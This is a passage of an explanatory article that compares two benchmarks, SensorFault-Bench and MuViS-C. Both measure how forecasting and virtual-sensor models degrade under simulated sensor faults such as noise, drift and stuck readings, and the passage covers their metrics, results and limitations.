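| Availability | StuckSensor | freezes a channel after its first reading |
| Availability | MissingData | freezes all channels together for about half of the history |

For example, to stretch the readings 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 by a factor of two, the code interpolates between them and returns 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. The channel then lags behind the others.

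Windmann and colleagues included a fault only if experts or studies of real sensing systems had described it and it could be applied to recorded data without simulating the physical process. They excluded faults in that process, such as a broken heater, because the dataset does not record how such a fault would have changed later readings.

### From severity to noisy readings

Each fault has a harmless setting θ_min and a strongest setting θ_max. A severity s between 0 and 1 selects a point between them:

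θ(s) = θ_min + s(θ_max − θ_min)

For Attenuation the settings run from 1 to 0.25, so a severity of 0.5 multiplies readings by 0.625. For Noise they run from 0 to 1, so θ(s) = s. If X is the clean history, with a row for each hour and a column for each channel, the corrupted history is

X′ = X + s(M ⊙ Z)

Z holds an independent draw from N(0, 1) for every reading. M has 1 in the columns of the affected channels and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries, so the other channels keep their clean values.

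Severity also determines how many channels the fault affects. For m continuous channels and s above 0, the number is

k(s) = 1 + ⌊s(⌈m/2⌉ − 1)⌋

where ⌈ ⌉ rounds up and ⌊ ⌋ rounds down. The evaluator chooses the k channels at random. On ETTh1, the fault affects one of the seven channels at severities below 1/3, two from there to 2/3, and three above that. A fourth channel joins only at a severity of exactly 1, which a random draw practically never produces. MissingData is exempt from the rule and always freezes every channel.

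A higher severity thus means both stronger noise and more affected channels. This keeps the scale simple, but the score cannot separate their effects on a model.

### Low degradation can go with high error

For each dataset, the evaluator draws 10,000 test windows at random, with replacement. Every model forecasts from the clean version of each window and from eight corrupted versions, one per fault. Each corrupted version has its own severity, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Degradation under fault p is again the corrupted error divided by the clean error, here mean squared errors averaged over all windows:

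D_p = MSE_p / MSE_c

Windmann and colleagues report each model's clean error, MSE_c, and its largest degradation and largest error over the eight faults. Degradation is a ratio whose denominator, the clean error, is the same for every fault, so the largest degradation and the largest error always come from the same fault. Windmann and colleagues average errors over windows before dividing, so a few windows with clean errors near zero cannot inflate the ratio.

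The Traffic results show why one number is not enough to describe a model's robustness. SeasonalNaive reuses past readings as its forecast, PatchTST is a transformer that processes the history in short segments, and ModernTCN is a convolutional network.

| Model on Traffic | Clean error | Worst degradation | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeasonalNaive | 1.270 | 1.210 | 1.537 |
| ModernTCN | 0.575 | 1.265 | 0.728 |
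| PatchTST | 0.453 | 1.676 | 0.759 |

SeasonalNaive has much lower degradation than PatchTST, but its error on clean data is higher than PatchTST's error under its worst fault. The worst fault adds similar amounts to the two models' errors (0.267 for SeasonalNaive and 0.306 for PatchTST), so their degradation ratios differ mainly because SeasonalNaive's clean error is much higher. A forecaster that ignored the sensors and always predicted the long-run average would have a perfect degradation of 1.

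The worst error can come from a different fault for each model. An operator mainly worried about frozen sensors should compare the models' errors under StuckSensor instead.

### Results for the forecasters

The comparison also includes DLinear (a linear model), GRU (a recurrent network), TSMixer (a network of fully connected layers) and Chronos-2 (a foundation model pretrained on many time series), for a total of seven forecasters. The model with the lowest error on clean data also had the lowest worst-case error on only one of the four datasets.

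| Dataset | Lowest clean error | Lowest degradation | Lowest worst error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing Air Tiantan | GRU, 0.281 | TSMixer, 1.153 | GRU, 0.352 |
| Penmanshiel WT08 | ModernTCN, 0.336 | GRU, 1.064 | GRU, 0.368 |
| ETTh1 | PatchTST, 0.431 | GRU, 1.064 | DLinear, 0.548 |
| Traffic | PatchTST, 0.453 | DLinear, 1.177 | ModernTCN, 0.728 |

On the turbine data, choosing ModernTCN over GRU for its lower clean error would reduce error by 0.010 in normal operation but increase it by 0.029 under the worst fault. On ETTh1, GRU's low degradation is less impressive because its clean error of 0.664 was the highest of all seven models, including the naive one.

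Noise was most often the worst fault on the two datasets with a single forecast target. On ETTh1 and Traffic, where models forecast every channel, StuckSensor or MissingData was worst for every model. Timing faults were never the worst in this comparison, so they did not affect the two worst-case scores.

Windmann and colleagues used Chronos-2 without training it on their datasets. On clean data, it roughly matched SeasonalNaive for PM2.5 (0.349 against 0.353) and did slightly worse for turbine power (0.401 against 0.389). It had the second-lowest degradation on both datasets but the highest on ETTh1 (1.448) and Traffic (1.911). Frozen sensors caused most of the degradation. The Traffic figure came from StuckSensor, while no value fault raised degradation on that dataset above 1.117.

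SensorFault-Bench suggests that a model that has not been trained on a particular system has to infer from context whether a flat signal means a broken sensor or a stable process. Giving the model a marker for faulty channels would test that explanation. The results cover one foundation model without adaptation, so they are weak evidence about how such models would perform after fine-tuning.

### Training methods that help against some faults

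Windmann and colleagues also tested seven methods for making forecasters more robust. One is adversarial training, which here uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to find harmful input changes to train on. Randomized training adds random disturbances to the training inputs, and fault augmentation adds simulated sensor faults. An ensemble combines the forecasts of several models. RevIN rescales each input window by its own mean and standard deviation, then reverses the rescaling in the forecast.

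The table shows the average change in worst degradation for five of these methods. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Beijing Air | Penmanshiel | ETTh1 | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | −0.136 | −0.059 | 0.000 | +0.023 |
| Randomized training | −0.146 | −0.036 | −0.004 | +0.011 |
| Fault augmentation | −0.039 | −0.019 | −0.001 | −0.025 |
| Ensemble | +0.007 | −0.023 | −0.005 | −0.019 |
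| RevIN | +0.053 | +0.110 | +0.124 | +0.267 |

PGD and randomized training both prepare a model for altered values. They helped most on the two datasets where value faults did the most damage, but slightly increased degradation on Traffic, where frozen readings dominated. The other two methods, a training loss that reduces the influence of outliers and averaging forecasts over noisy copies of the input, brought no consistent improvement.

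Fault augmentation had the best average on Traffic, but mostly because it helped PatchTST, whose degradation fell by 0.174. The other four models worsened by 0.012 on average. Windmann and colleagues found the same pattern when they retrained everything with two other seeds.

SensorFault-Bench keeps the training faults separate from the eight test faults, but some are closely similar. One training fault repeats the last valid reading during short bursts of lost data, and the model also receives repeated readings under the two availability faults used for testing. Gains from training on simulated faults may shrink when the test faults are less similar, as Mintun and colleagues found for images.

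RevIN lowered clean error on Traffic by 0.063 and raised the worst error by 0.071. A constant offset shows how this can happen. If a fault adds b to a channel's whole history, the window's mean also rises by b. RevIN subtracts that mean, so the network's input looks normal, but RevIN then adds the mean back to the output, which makes the channel's forecast too high by b. RevIN increased average degradation under both Drift and StuckSensor on all four datasets. Windmann and colleagues consider the altered window statistics a possible cause but did not isolate their effect.

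### How the forecast target changes the worst fault

The datasets differ in many ways, so the main comparison cannot show why value faults dominate on some and availability faults on others. Windmann and colleagues therefore varied the task within ETTh1. They kept the seven input channels and the eight faults, but had the models forecast either all seven channels or only the transformer's oil temperature, over the next 96 or 6 hours.

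| Forecast | PatchTST clean error | PatchTST degradation | Models with a value fault as their worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| All channels, 96 hours | 0.431 | 1.312 | 0 of 7 |
| Oil temperature, 96 hours | 0.111 | 1.757 | 7 of 7 |
| All channels, 6 hours | 0.243 | 1.345 | 1 of 7 |
| Oil temperature, 6 hours | 0.018 | 6.220 | 7 of 7 |

The worst class of fault depended heavily on the target but hardly at all on the horizon. A transformer operator would conclude that frozen sensors are the main danger after testing the full forecast, but that noise and attenuation are the main dangers after testing only the oil temperature.

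The very high degradation in the last row is largely a matter of arithmetic, which is easiest to follow for SeasonalNaive. Since it reuses old readings, any noise in the target's readings passes directly into its forecast. At severity s, the noise variance is s² and the chance that the target channel is affected is about s/2. Averaged over all severities, Noise therefore adds about

∫₀¹ s² · (s/2) ds = 1/8

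to the mean squared error. With the exact channel counts, the figure is 0.127 on ETTh1 and Beijing Air and 0.126 on Penmanshiel.

| Target and horizon | Clean error | Predicted error under Noise | Reported error under Noise | Reported degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine power, 6 hours | 0.389 | 0.515 | 0.514 | 1.320 |
| PM2.5, 6 hours | 0.353 | 0.480 | 0.477 | 1.353 |
| Oil temperature, 96 hours | 0.132 | 0.259 | 0.261 | 1.973 |
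| Oil temperature, 6 hours | 0.021 | 0.148 | 0.160 | 7.498 |

The same noise adds nearly the same amount to the error in all four tasks, but degradation ranges from 1.3 to 7.5 because the clean errors differ. A task can therefore show higher degradation just because it is easier, so comparing degradation across datasets is misleading.

This arithmetic does not explain why availability faults do relatively little harm to oil-temperature forecasts. A likely reason is that oil temperature changes slowly. SeasonalNaive typically misses it by 0.14 standard deviations (√0.021) over the 6-hour horizon and by 0.36 over the 96-hour horizon. Old readings therefore predict new ones well, and a frozen sensor loses little information. Windmann and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they caution that the ETTh1 experiment, which used one training seed, does not account for differences between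 datasets.

### Repeating the test with new evaluation seeds

Windmann and colleagues tested the same trained models with five evaluation seeds. For each seed, they drew a new sample of 10,000 windows and new severities, affected channels and noise values. The table compares degradation under the four additional seeds with the original result. The rank correlation shown is the lowest between any two seeds, and a value of 1 means that both ranked the seven models identically. The last two columns give the agreement for the least favourable seed.

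| Dataset | Average change | Largest change | Lowest rank correlation | Same worst fault | Same worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing Air Tiantan | 0.037 | 0.106 | 0.964 | 4 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Penmanshiel WT08 | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.929 | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| ETTh1 | 0.004 | 0.015 | 1.000 | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Traffic | 0.008 | 0.062 | 1.000 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

Rankings by worst error were also fairly stable. The lowest correlation was 0.857 on Beijing Air and at least 0.964 on the other datasets. The model with the lowest clean error changed only on Penmanshiel, where ModernTCN and DLinear were nearly tied.

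Which fault ranks worst is less stable than the score because two faults can produce almost the same error. A small change in the random draws can reverse their order while barely changing the maximum error. For Beijing Air in particular, it is safer to report that a model is weak against value faults than that it is weakest against Noise.

The 50,000 windows drawn across the five seeds provide less evidence than 50,000 independent windows would. The test portion of each dataset has only about 3,400 to 5,200 possible windows, so each seed draws each window two or three times on average, with different faults. Neighbouring windows also share 95 of their 96 input hours. ETTh1's test period lasts about 145 days, and every seed draws from the same days, so the audit cannot show whether the rankings would hold in another season.

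### Changing severity, channels and fault definitions

The default test gives mild and severe faults equal weight. In one check, Windmann and colleagues instead drew severity s from a distribution that favours mild faults, with density 2(1 − s), which lowers the average severity from 1/2 to 1/3. Each dataset kept the same model with the lowest degradation, and the worst class stayed the same in 26 of 28 cases.

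Weighting the scores toward mild faults changed which model had the lowest worst error on two datasets. On Penmanshiel, ModernTCN overtook GRU by only 0.001. On Traffic, PatchTST overtook ModernTCN, with its worst error falling from 0.759 to 0.624 while ModernTCN's fell from 0.728 to 0.666. PatchTST is more accurate on clean data but loses more accuracy under severe faults, so the choice between them depends on how common severe faults are, which the benchmark does not estimate. The same weighting also reversed 5 of the 24 average effects of three training methods. RevIN, for example, went from raising the worst Traffic error by 0.071 to lowering it by 0.002.

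Another check fixed the share of affected channels at a quarter or a half at every severity, for all faults except MissingData. Affecting a quarter of the channels lowered average degradation by 0.04 to 0.10, depending on the dataset, and affecting half raised it by 0.07 to 0.15. The formulas explain the direction of these changes. For example, averaged over all channels and severities, the Noise fault adds a variance of about 1/8 by default, 1/12 with a quarter of the channels affected, and 1/6 with half.

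The worst class never changed in this check, but the worst fault within it sometimes did. With half of Traffic's channels affected, only two of the seven models kept their original worst fault. The other five must have switched between MissingData and StuckSensor, the only two faults in that class. Of the two, only StuckSensor becomes stronger with this change.

Other fault definitions mattered less. Drift and Spike normally push readings upwards, and reversing their direction did not change any leader or worst class. Windmann and colleagues also examined TimeCompress, which speeds through the readings until they run out, then repeats the last one. On average the repeated value fills 29% of the altered section, so the fault partly resembles a frozen sensor. Removing TimeCompress did not affect the worst-case scores, because it was never any model's worst fault.

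When degradation was averaged over all eight faults instead of taken from the worst one, the model with the lowest degradation changed only on Traffic, from DLinear to GRU. Windmann and colleagues prefer the maximum partly because the average treats all faults as equally likely. However, the maximum depends on how strong the designers made each fault relative to the others, and none of their checks varied the strongest settings. If Noise reached only half a standard deviation, it would add 1/32 to SeasonalNaive's error instead of 1/8. Its degradation on turbine power under Noise would then be 1.08 instead of 1.32, and another fault might become the worst.

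### Choosing and retraining the models

Selecting models on clean validation data suits an operator who does not know in advance which faults will occur. Windmann and colleagues also tried choosing each training method's settings by the worst error on corrupted validation data. This changed the selected settings in 18 of 28 searches and made some methods look better. For example, fault augmentation's average effect on Beijing Air improved from −0.039 to −0.090. But the overall pattern held. PGD was still the most balanced training method, and RevIN still increased degradation.

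Retraining the forecasters with two more seeds did not change which models led in any of the three quantities on any of the four datasets. For most models, degradation varied by no more than about 0.1 between training seeds, but it varied much more for PatchTST on Beijing Air.

| Training seed | Clean error | Worst degradation | Worst fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.338 | 1.376 | Noise |
| 1001 | 0.333 | 3.460 | Spike |
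| 1002 | 0.330 | 1.347 | Noise |

The three versions perform similarly on clean data, but a single extreme reading degrades the second version's performance far more than the others'. The gap of 2.1 is about 20 times the largest change that Windmann and colleagues found with new evaluation seeds.

To find the cause of PatchTST's degradation, SensorFault-Bench compared the 14 settings at seed 1001 whose clean validation loss was within 3% of the best. Four settings combined a wide internal representation with a high learning rate, and their degradation averaged 2.39, with Spike as the worst fault. The other ten averaged 1.33. One of the four fragile settings had the lowest clean validation loss, by less than 1%. Since the settings also differed in other ways, the comparison does not prove that width and learning rate were responsible.

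One fragile model can also distort the results for training methods. At seed 1001, fault augmentation appeared to reduce average degradation on Beijing Air by 0.218, but by only 0.018 when PatchTST was excluded. An evaluator with a limited budget may therefore learn more from retraining a few times than from adding noise draws, at least on this dataset.

### Where the fault sizes come from

The faults are well documented, but the evidence for their sizes is weaker. Windmann and colleagues list the earlier measurements and experiments that guided them.

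| Fault | Size in earlier work | Strongest benchmark setting |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | offsets of 1.2–60% of the nominal value | 0.75 SD |
| Attenuation | scale factors of 0.3–0.7 | 0.25 |
| Noise | 0.5, 1.5 and 3 times the local SD | 1 SD of the training data |
| Spike | isolated outliers, no size listed | 7.5 SD |
| TimeStretch, TimeCompress | delays and poor timestamps, no rate listed | one-fifth and ten times normal speed |
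| StuckSensor | frozen readings, no duration listed | 95 of 96 hours |
| MissingData | gaps from transmission delays, no duration listed | about half of the history |

The offset and scale figures come from *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications* by Balaban, Saxena and colleagues, who took the offsets from the aerospace literature. They note that few recorded sensor faults exist and that particular faults are hard to produce on purpose. The noise figures come from *Sensor Faults*, a study by Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan of how often faults occur in real deployments. These figures describe noise that the researchers injected into real recordings, not noise that occurred naturally.

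Even the reported sizes have no fixed equivalent in the benchmark's units, because the conversion depends on each sensor's mean and standard deviation. For the pressure sensor with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, the strongest Drift setting, 0.75 standard deviations, is an offset of 3.75, or 3.75% of the mean. A 60% offset would be 12 standard deviations, 16 times that setting. For a sensor whose readings vary widely around a small mean, 0.75 standard deviations could exceed 60% of the mean.

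Sharma and colleagues also scaled their noise differently, using the local standard deviation, which for a slowly changing signal is usually smaller than the standard deviation of the whole record. Their noise lasted from under 15 minutes to over six hours, whereas the benchmark's noise covers all 96 hours.

Windmann and colleagues set the remaining values to standardize the test across datasets. For example, they limited faults to half the channels, although a real fault can affect more. They mention a buoy on which low battery voltage affected every temperature sensor at once. They describe the strongest settings as stress tests and make no claim about how often such faults occur in the field.

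Low degradation is evidence of robustness only to the tested faults. The benchmark leaves out combined faults, faults that persist in the target sensor, and plants where the forecast feeds back into the controls. Windmann and colleagues recommend a final check against recorded faults. An operator who has these recordings can also use them to choose the channel limit, the severity distribution and the strongest fault settings, but the resulting scores won't be comparable with the published ones.

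## MuViS-C: ten fault types applied to virtual sensors

A virtual sensor estimates the present value of a hard-to-measure quantity from instruments that are easier to install, whereas the models in SensorFault-Bench predict later readings. Brandt and colleagues built MuViS-C, a benchmark that applies ten simulated faults to the inputs of virtual sensors. They found that the most robust model depends on the type of fault. The fault formulas also produce disturbances of very different sizes at the same severity, which explains much of why some faults seem harder than others.

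### Virtual sensors and their data

A virtual sensor, called a "soft sensor" in chemical engineering, is software that estimates a quantity from other measurements. Some quantities can't be measured directly. For example, a battery's state of charge has to be inferred from current, voltage and temperature. Other quantities are measured too rarely. *Soft Sensor Modeling Method Considering Higher-Order Moments of Prediction Residuals* (Ma, Ji and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulated chemical plant with 41 measured variables, 19 of which are chemical compositions sampled much less often than the rest. A virtual sensor can estimate a composition between samples.

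*MuViS* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) had already assembled the data for a benchmark without injected faults. In each task, the model receives a window of readings that ends at time t₀ and estimates the target at t₀. Training requires known target values, which usually come from better equipment. In the heart rate task, the inputs come from a wristband and the target from an electrocardiogram recorded at the chest.

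| Data | Input channels | Window | Estimated quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing air quality (two datasets) | 9 | 24 hours | particles (PM2.5 or PM10) |
| Panasonic battery | 7 | 12 seconds | state of charge |
| PPG-DaLiA wristband | 6 | 8 seconds | heart rate |
| Race cars (three datasets) | 22 | 1 second | sideways velocity |
| Automated test car | 11 | 50 seconds | tyre temperature |
| Tennessee Eastman plant | 33 | 1 hour | concentration of one chemical |

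The Tennessee Eastman plant data come from a computer simulation, and the other eight datasets are recordings. MuViS-C reports 22 input channels for the race cars, but MuViS reports 12.

### One faulty channel at a time

Brandt and colleagues standardize each channel, then apply one fault to one channel and leave the others clean. In the formulas below, x is the standardized reading, s is the severity, and t is the reading's index, from 0 to T − 1, in a window of T readings.

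| Fault | Corrupted reading |
|---|---|
| Offset | x + 3s |
| Gaussian noise | x + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, (3s)²) |
| Linear drift | x + 3s·t/(T − 1) |
| Quadratic drift | x + 3s·(t/(T − 1))² |
| Scaling | x(1 + 2s) |
| Growing scaling | x(1 + 2s·t/(T − 1)) |
| Outliers | with probability 0.3s, x + δ, with δ uniform between −3 and 3 |
| Hard trimming | x, cut off at ±3(1 − s) |
| Soft trimming | x, with any excess beyond ±3(1 − s) reduced to 40% |
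| Stuck value | 3s |

Brandt and colleagues set the scale parameter k to 3 because a common rule of thumb treats readings more than three standard deviations from the mean as anomalies.

MuViS-C applies each fault type to every channel at 20 severities, from 0.05 to 1. For the Tennessee Eastman plant, 10 fault types, 33 channels and 20 severities make 6,600 settings per model. Because every sensor fails in turn, the results do not depend on a random choice of faulty sensor. The evaluation seed, 42 by default, affects only Gaussian noise and outliers, since the other eight formulas contain no random values.

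Brandt and colleagues trained each model once per dataset and computed confidence intervals by resampling the test windows. The intervals therefore don't include the variation between training runs, which was large for one forecaster in SensorFault-Bench.

### Average error, degradation and the crossing point

All three measures start from the root-mean-square error, or RMSE, of the model's estimates. The mean performance under corruption, mPC, is the average RMSE over every fault, channel and severity. Dividing it by the clean error gives the degradation, which Brandt and colleagues call rPC:

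rPC = mPC / RMSE_clean

Windmann and colleagues divide mean squared errors instead, so a degradation of 4 in SensorFault-Bench corresponds to about 2 in MuViS-C.

The third measure compares the model with a naive predictor that ignores the sensors and always gives the mean target value of the training data. The baseline crossing severity is the lowest severity at which any fault in any channel makes the model no better than that:

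s_cross = min { s : RMSE(fault, channel, s) ≥ RMSE_naive for some fault and channel }

XGBoost's results on the Tennessee Eastman data show why an average should be reported with a worst-case measure. Its degradation is only 1.007, meaning that faults raise its error by 0.7% on average. Yet at a severity of 0.25, at least one fault raises its error to the naive baseline's level or higher. The published ratios imply that the baseline's error is 1.31 times XGBoost's clean error, so that fault raises the error by at least 31%. This has little effect on the average because the average also includes thousands of harmless settings.

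The same ratio is also the degradation at which a model's error reaches the naive error. It is 1.31 for XGBoost on the Tennessee Eastman data and about 27 for ModernTCN on the battery data. ModernTCN's degradation on the battery data is 9.2, the highest in the benchmark, but its average error under faults is still about a third of the naive error. Low degradation on the Tennessee Eastman data is therefore weak evidence of robustness, because the models had little accuracy to lose.

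Of the 81 combinations of model and dataset, 75 cross the baseline somewhere on the grid. Differences between models are statistically significant for mPC and rPC but not for crossing severity (p = 0.187).

### The type of fault decides the winner

Brandt and colleagues tested six ordinary models. XGBoost and CatBoost combine many decision trees, and the other four are neural networks: ModernTCN, PatchTSMixer, xLSTM-Mixer and a transformer, TST. They also trained TST in three ways meant to make it robust:

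- TST-PGD uses PGD adversarial training, as in SensorFault-Bench.
- TST-ISensD trains with randomly chosen channels set to zero, which is the mean of a standardized channel.
- TST-F2F first learns to reconstruct readings after zeroing, offsets or Gaussian noise have corrupted them, and then learns the estimation task.

The table gives degradation as a geometric mean over the nine datasets. The "all models" column also averages over the nine models. The last column lists the model with the lowest error under each fault, after scaling errors on each dataset by the best model's errors.

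| Fault | All models | XGBoost | Lowest degradation | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft trimming | 1.073 | 1.047 | TST-ISensD, 1.017 | ModernTCN |
| Hard trimming | 1.134 | 1.089 | TST-ISensD, 1.020 | ModernTCN |
| Outliers | 1.189 | 1.067 | XGBoost, 1.067 | ModernTCN |
| Growing scaling | 1.289 | 1.143 | TST-PGD, 1.127 | CatBoost |
| Quadratic drift | 1.451 | 1.338 | TST-F2F, 1.153 | TST-F2F |
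| Scaling | 1.460 | 1.216 | TST-PGD, 1.215 | CatBoost |
| Gaussian noise | 1.547 | 1.255 | XGBoost, 1.255 | xLSTM-Mixer |
| Linear drift | 1.552 | 1.396 | TST-F2F, 1.205 | TST-F2F |
| Offset | 1.809 | 1.548 | TST-F2F, 1.365 | TST-F2F |
| Stuck value | 1.922 | 1.634 | TST-F2F, 1.456 | TST-F2F |

XGBoost does better than TST-F2F under Gaussian noise (1.255 vs. 1.534) but worse under offsets (1.548 vs. 1.365), so an evaluator who tested only one of these faults would prefer the model that does worse on the other. Some other differences are too small to matter, such as the 0.001 between TST-PGD and XGBoost on scaling.

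Brandt and colleagues did not test why trees resist noise and outliers. One plausible reason is that a tree only compares readings with thresholds. Once an outlier has passed the last threshold, making it more extreme has no further effect. Independent errors push some readings up and others down, but an offset moves every reading in the window the same way, so many comparisons can give the wrong result at once.

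The transformers' results partly reflect what they were trained on. At full severity, hard trimming sets the channel to a constant zero, the same change TST-ISensD is trained on. TST-ISensD gave no protection against Gaussian noise, with a degradation of 1.890 compared with 1.839 for the ordinary TST. Training data does not fully explain the results, though, because TST-F2F was trained on Gaussian noise and noise was still its worst fault.

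Which model does best also depends on the measure. In six of the ten rows, the model with the lowest error is not the one with the lowest degradation, and XGBoost never has the lowest error. Its clean error is about 41% higher than ModernTCN's on average, which makes its degradation look better. XGBoost still has the best average rank on mPC, because it is rarely far behind on any dataset.

### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

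The first two columns of the next table show errors divided by the best model's error on each dataset, so a value of 1 would mean the best result on every dataset.

| Model | Clean error | Error under faults | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernTCN | 1.027 | 1.403 | 2.112 |
| xLSTM-Mixer | 1.222 | 1.209 | 1.529 |
| CatBoost | 1.297 | 1.162 | 1.385 |
| TST | 1.329 | 1.476 | 1.716 |
| XGBoost | 1.449 | 1.202 | 1.281 |
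| TST-F2F | 1.601 | 1.318 | 1.272 |
| TST-ISensD | 1.687 | 1.618 | 1.482 |
| TST-PGD | 1.764 | 1.430 | 1.253 |
| PatchTSMixer | 1.889 | 1.705 | 1.395 |

ModernTCN is the most accurate model on clean data and has the highest degradation. All three kinds of robust training lowered TST's degradation but raised its clean error by 20% to 33%. TST-F2F's error under faults fell by 11%, which makes its training worthwhile if faults are common. TST-PGD's error under faults fell by only 3%, and TST-ISensD's rose by 10%.

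The heart-rate results show how misleading degradation can be. Adversarial training reduced TST's degradation from 1.82 to 1.18 but nearly doubled its clean error, from 6.9 to 13.1 beats per minute. The ordinary TST had an average error of 12.5 with a faulty sensor, which is lower than the adversarially trained version's clean error.

TST-ISensD is better suited to a system that can detect a faulty channel and replace its values with their mean. Assuming the detector makes no mistakes, TST-ISensD's degradation was 1.034, compared with 1.358 for XGBoost and 1.718 for the ordinary TST.

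### Rankings shift between datasets

ModernTCN had the lowest error on clean data for both heart rate and tyre temperature. Under faults, it still had the lowest average error for heart rate, at 5.3 beats per minute compared with 9.7 for the next best model. For tyre temperature, its error rose from 2.4 degrees on clean data to 11.4 under faults, which was the highest of the nine models and worse than always predicting the mean temperature. XGBoost's error under faults was 4.4 degrees.

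TST-F2F varied just as much across datasets. On the battery data and all three race-car datasets, no single fault made it as bad as the naive predictor. On heart rate and the Tennessee Eastman data, it became that bad at the lowest severity tested.

These reversals support Brandt and colleagues' conclusion that a benchmark needs several domains, but the evidence is uneven. The tyre data have only 280 test windows, while the Tennessee Eastman data have 470,500. Even the larger number overstates the evidence, because those windows come from 500 simulated runs and neighbouring windows share 19 of their 20 readings.

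### Equal severity does not mean equal disturbance

Every fault uses the same severity scale from 0 to 1, so readers may compare faults at equal severity. Brandt and colleagues do not report how much each fault changes the readings, but their formulas determine the size of each change. The calculation below assumes a long window and a channel with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

At full severity, an offset changes every reading by 3, so its root-mean-square size is 3, the same as for Gaussian noise. Linear drift grows from 0 to 3, and the average of (t/(T − 1))² over a long window is 1/3, so its size is 3/√3, or 1.73. For quadratic drift, the average of (t/(T − 1))⁴ is 1/5, so the size is 3/√5, or 1.34. An outlier is uniform between −3 and 3, so its mean square is 3, but only 30% of readings receive one, so the size over all readings is √(0.3 × 3), or 0.95. A stuck value replaces x with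 3, so the change is 3 − x and its size is √(9 + 1), or 3.16.

The benchmark averages over all 20 severities, so the table also gives the average size across them. For trimming, this average assumes Gaussian readings.

| Fault | Size at full severity | Average size | Degradation, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft trimming | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.073 |
| Hard trimming | 1.00 | 0.34 | 1.134 |
| Outliers | 0.95 | 0.65 | 1.189 |
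| Growing scaling | 1.15 | 0.61 | 1.289 |
| Quadratic drift | 1.34 | 0.70 | 1.451 |
| Scaling | 2.00 | 1.05 | 1.460 |
| Gaussian noise | 3.00 | 1.58 | 1.547 |
| Linear drift | 1.73 | 0.91 | 1.552 |
| Offset | 3.00 | 1.58 | 1.809 |
| Stuck value | 3.16 | 1.94 | 1.922 |

Ranking the faults by difficulty gives almost the same order as ranking them by size, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The finding that stuck values are the hardest fault and trimming the easiest therefore mostly reflects how large the designers made each fault, rather than its type.

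The exceptions are more informative. Offsets do more damage than Gaussian noise of the same size, as one would expect if models partly average the noise away. Linear drift is little more than half the size of Gaussian noise but does as much damage. This may be because drift is largest at the end of the window, which is the moment the model has to estimate, and the last reading is off by 3, just as with an offset.

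Dividing the rise in error by the average fault size gives only a rough idea of harm per unit, because harm need not grow in proportion to size. The ratio is highest for quadratic drift (0.64) and second highest for linear drift (0.61), compared with 0.51 for offsets, 0.48 for stuck values, 0.35 for Gaussian noise and 0.29 for outliers.

A better comparison would match the faults by the size of the change they cause. A root-mean-square change of 0.9 corresponds to a severity of 0.30 for offsets and Gaussian noise, 0.45 for scaling, 0.52 for linear drift, 0.67 for quadratic drift and 0.90 for outliers. The published grid has severities close to all of these, so anyone with the raw results could make the comparison without running a model. It would have to exclude soft trimming, which never causes a change above 0.6, and stuck values, which never cause one below 1.

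Trimming and stuck values also show how arbitrary the severity scale is. Hard trimming at severity 1 holds the channel at its mean, and so does a stuck value at severity 0, so the same corrupted data sit at opposite ends of the two scales. This affects the crossing severity. In 19 of the 81 combinations, the model crosses the naive baseline at severity 0.05. This may only mean that the model depends on that sensor, rather than that it is extremely sensitive to slight disturbances, because a stuck value at that severity already removes all of the channel's information.

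Because the faults differ in size, the larger ones carry more weight in the overall scores. Comparisons of two models under the same fault are unaffected, so the winner for each fault remains valid.

### The scale of three standard deviations

Brandt and colleagues say they have not tested whether another value of k would change the model rankings. The rule of thumb behind k = 3 is meant for flagging suspicious readings, not for estimating how large faults get. The rule also fits some formulas better than others. With Gaussian noise, 3 is the standard deviation of the error, so nearly a third of readings move by more than 3. With scaling, k is a multiplier, unrelated to standard deviations.

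Changing k would change the relative sizes of the faults. Lowering it to 1.5 would halve offsets, noise, drift and outliers, and would reduce scaling to a quarter, because the size of scaling depends on k − 1. Hard trimming would be unchanged at full severity and stronger at lower ones, because its limits would start closer to the mean. At full severity, the sizes would be 1.00 for hard trimming, 0.87 for linear drift and 0.50 for scaling, the reverse of their present order. Models that cope well with trimming would probably rise in the overall ranking.

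The formulas also apply offsets, drifts and stuck values only in the upward direction. Reversing the direction made little difference in SensorFault-Bench, but it may matter for other models and data.

### Faults in several channels

Brandt and colleagues also leave simultaneous faults in several sensors for future work. Corrupting one sensor at a time shows which channel causes the loss of accuracy, but real faults can coincide. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models*, which covers experimental fusion reactors, notes that sensor failures there cluster when the plasma is about to become unstable, which is when operators most need a reliable estimate.

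Results for one faulty sensor may not carry over to several faulty sensors. Suppose one model averages two thermometers and another uses the difference between them. If one thermometer reads 3 degrees too high, the first model's input is off by 1.5 degrees and the second's by 3. If both read 3 degrees too high, the first model's input is off by 3 degrees and the second's is correct.

A single broken instrument can affect several channels. The battery data have three measured channels and four engineered ones, presumably calculated from the measurements. A faulty voltage sensor would then disturb some of the engineered channels too, but the benchmark corrupts only one channel. In the Tennessee Eastman data, 11 of the 33 inputs are settings that the control system adjusts, so a third of the simulated sensor faults there affect control settings rather than sensor readings.

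Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. The plant's 33 channels form 528 pairs, which would require 105,600 settings per model even if both channels always had the same fault at the same severity. An evaluator would have to sample the pairs at random, and the evaluation seed would then matter much more than it does now.

### Adding noise to a simulated plant and to a recording

In the early 1990s, the Eastman company published a simulated plant, based on a real process, as a test problem for control engineers. The simulator adds Gaussian noise to every output, with a standard deviation typical of the kind of instrument that measures it, according to *Features of Linear Models that May Compromise Model-Based, Plant-Wide Control Techniques* (2022).

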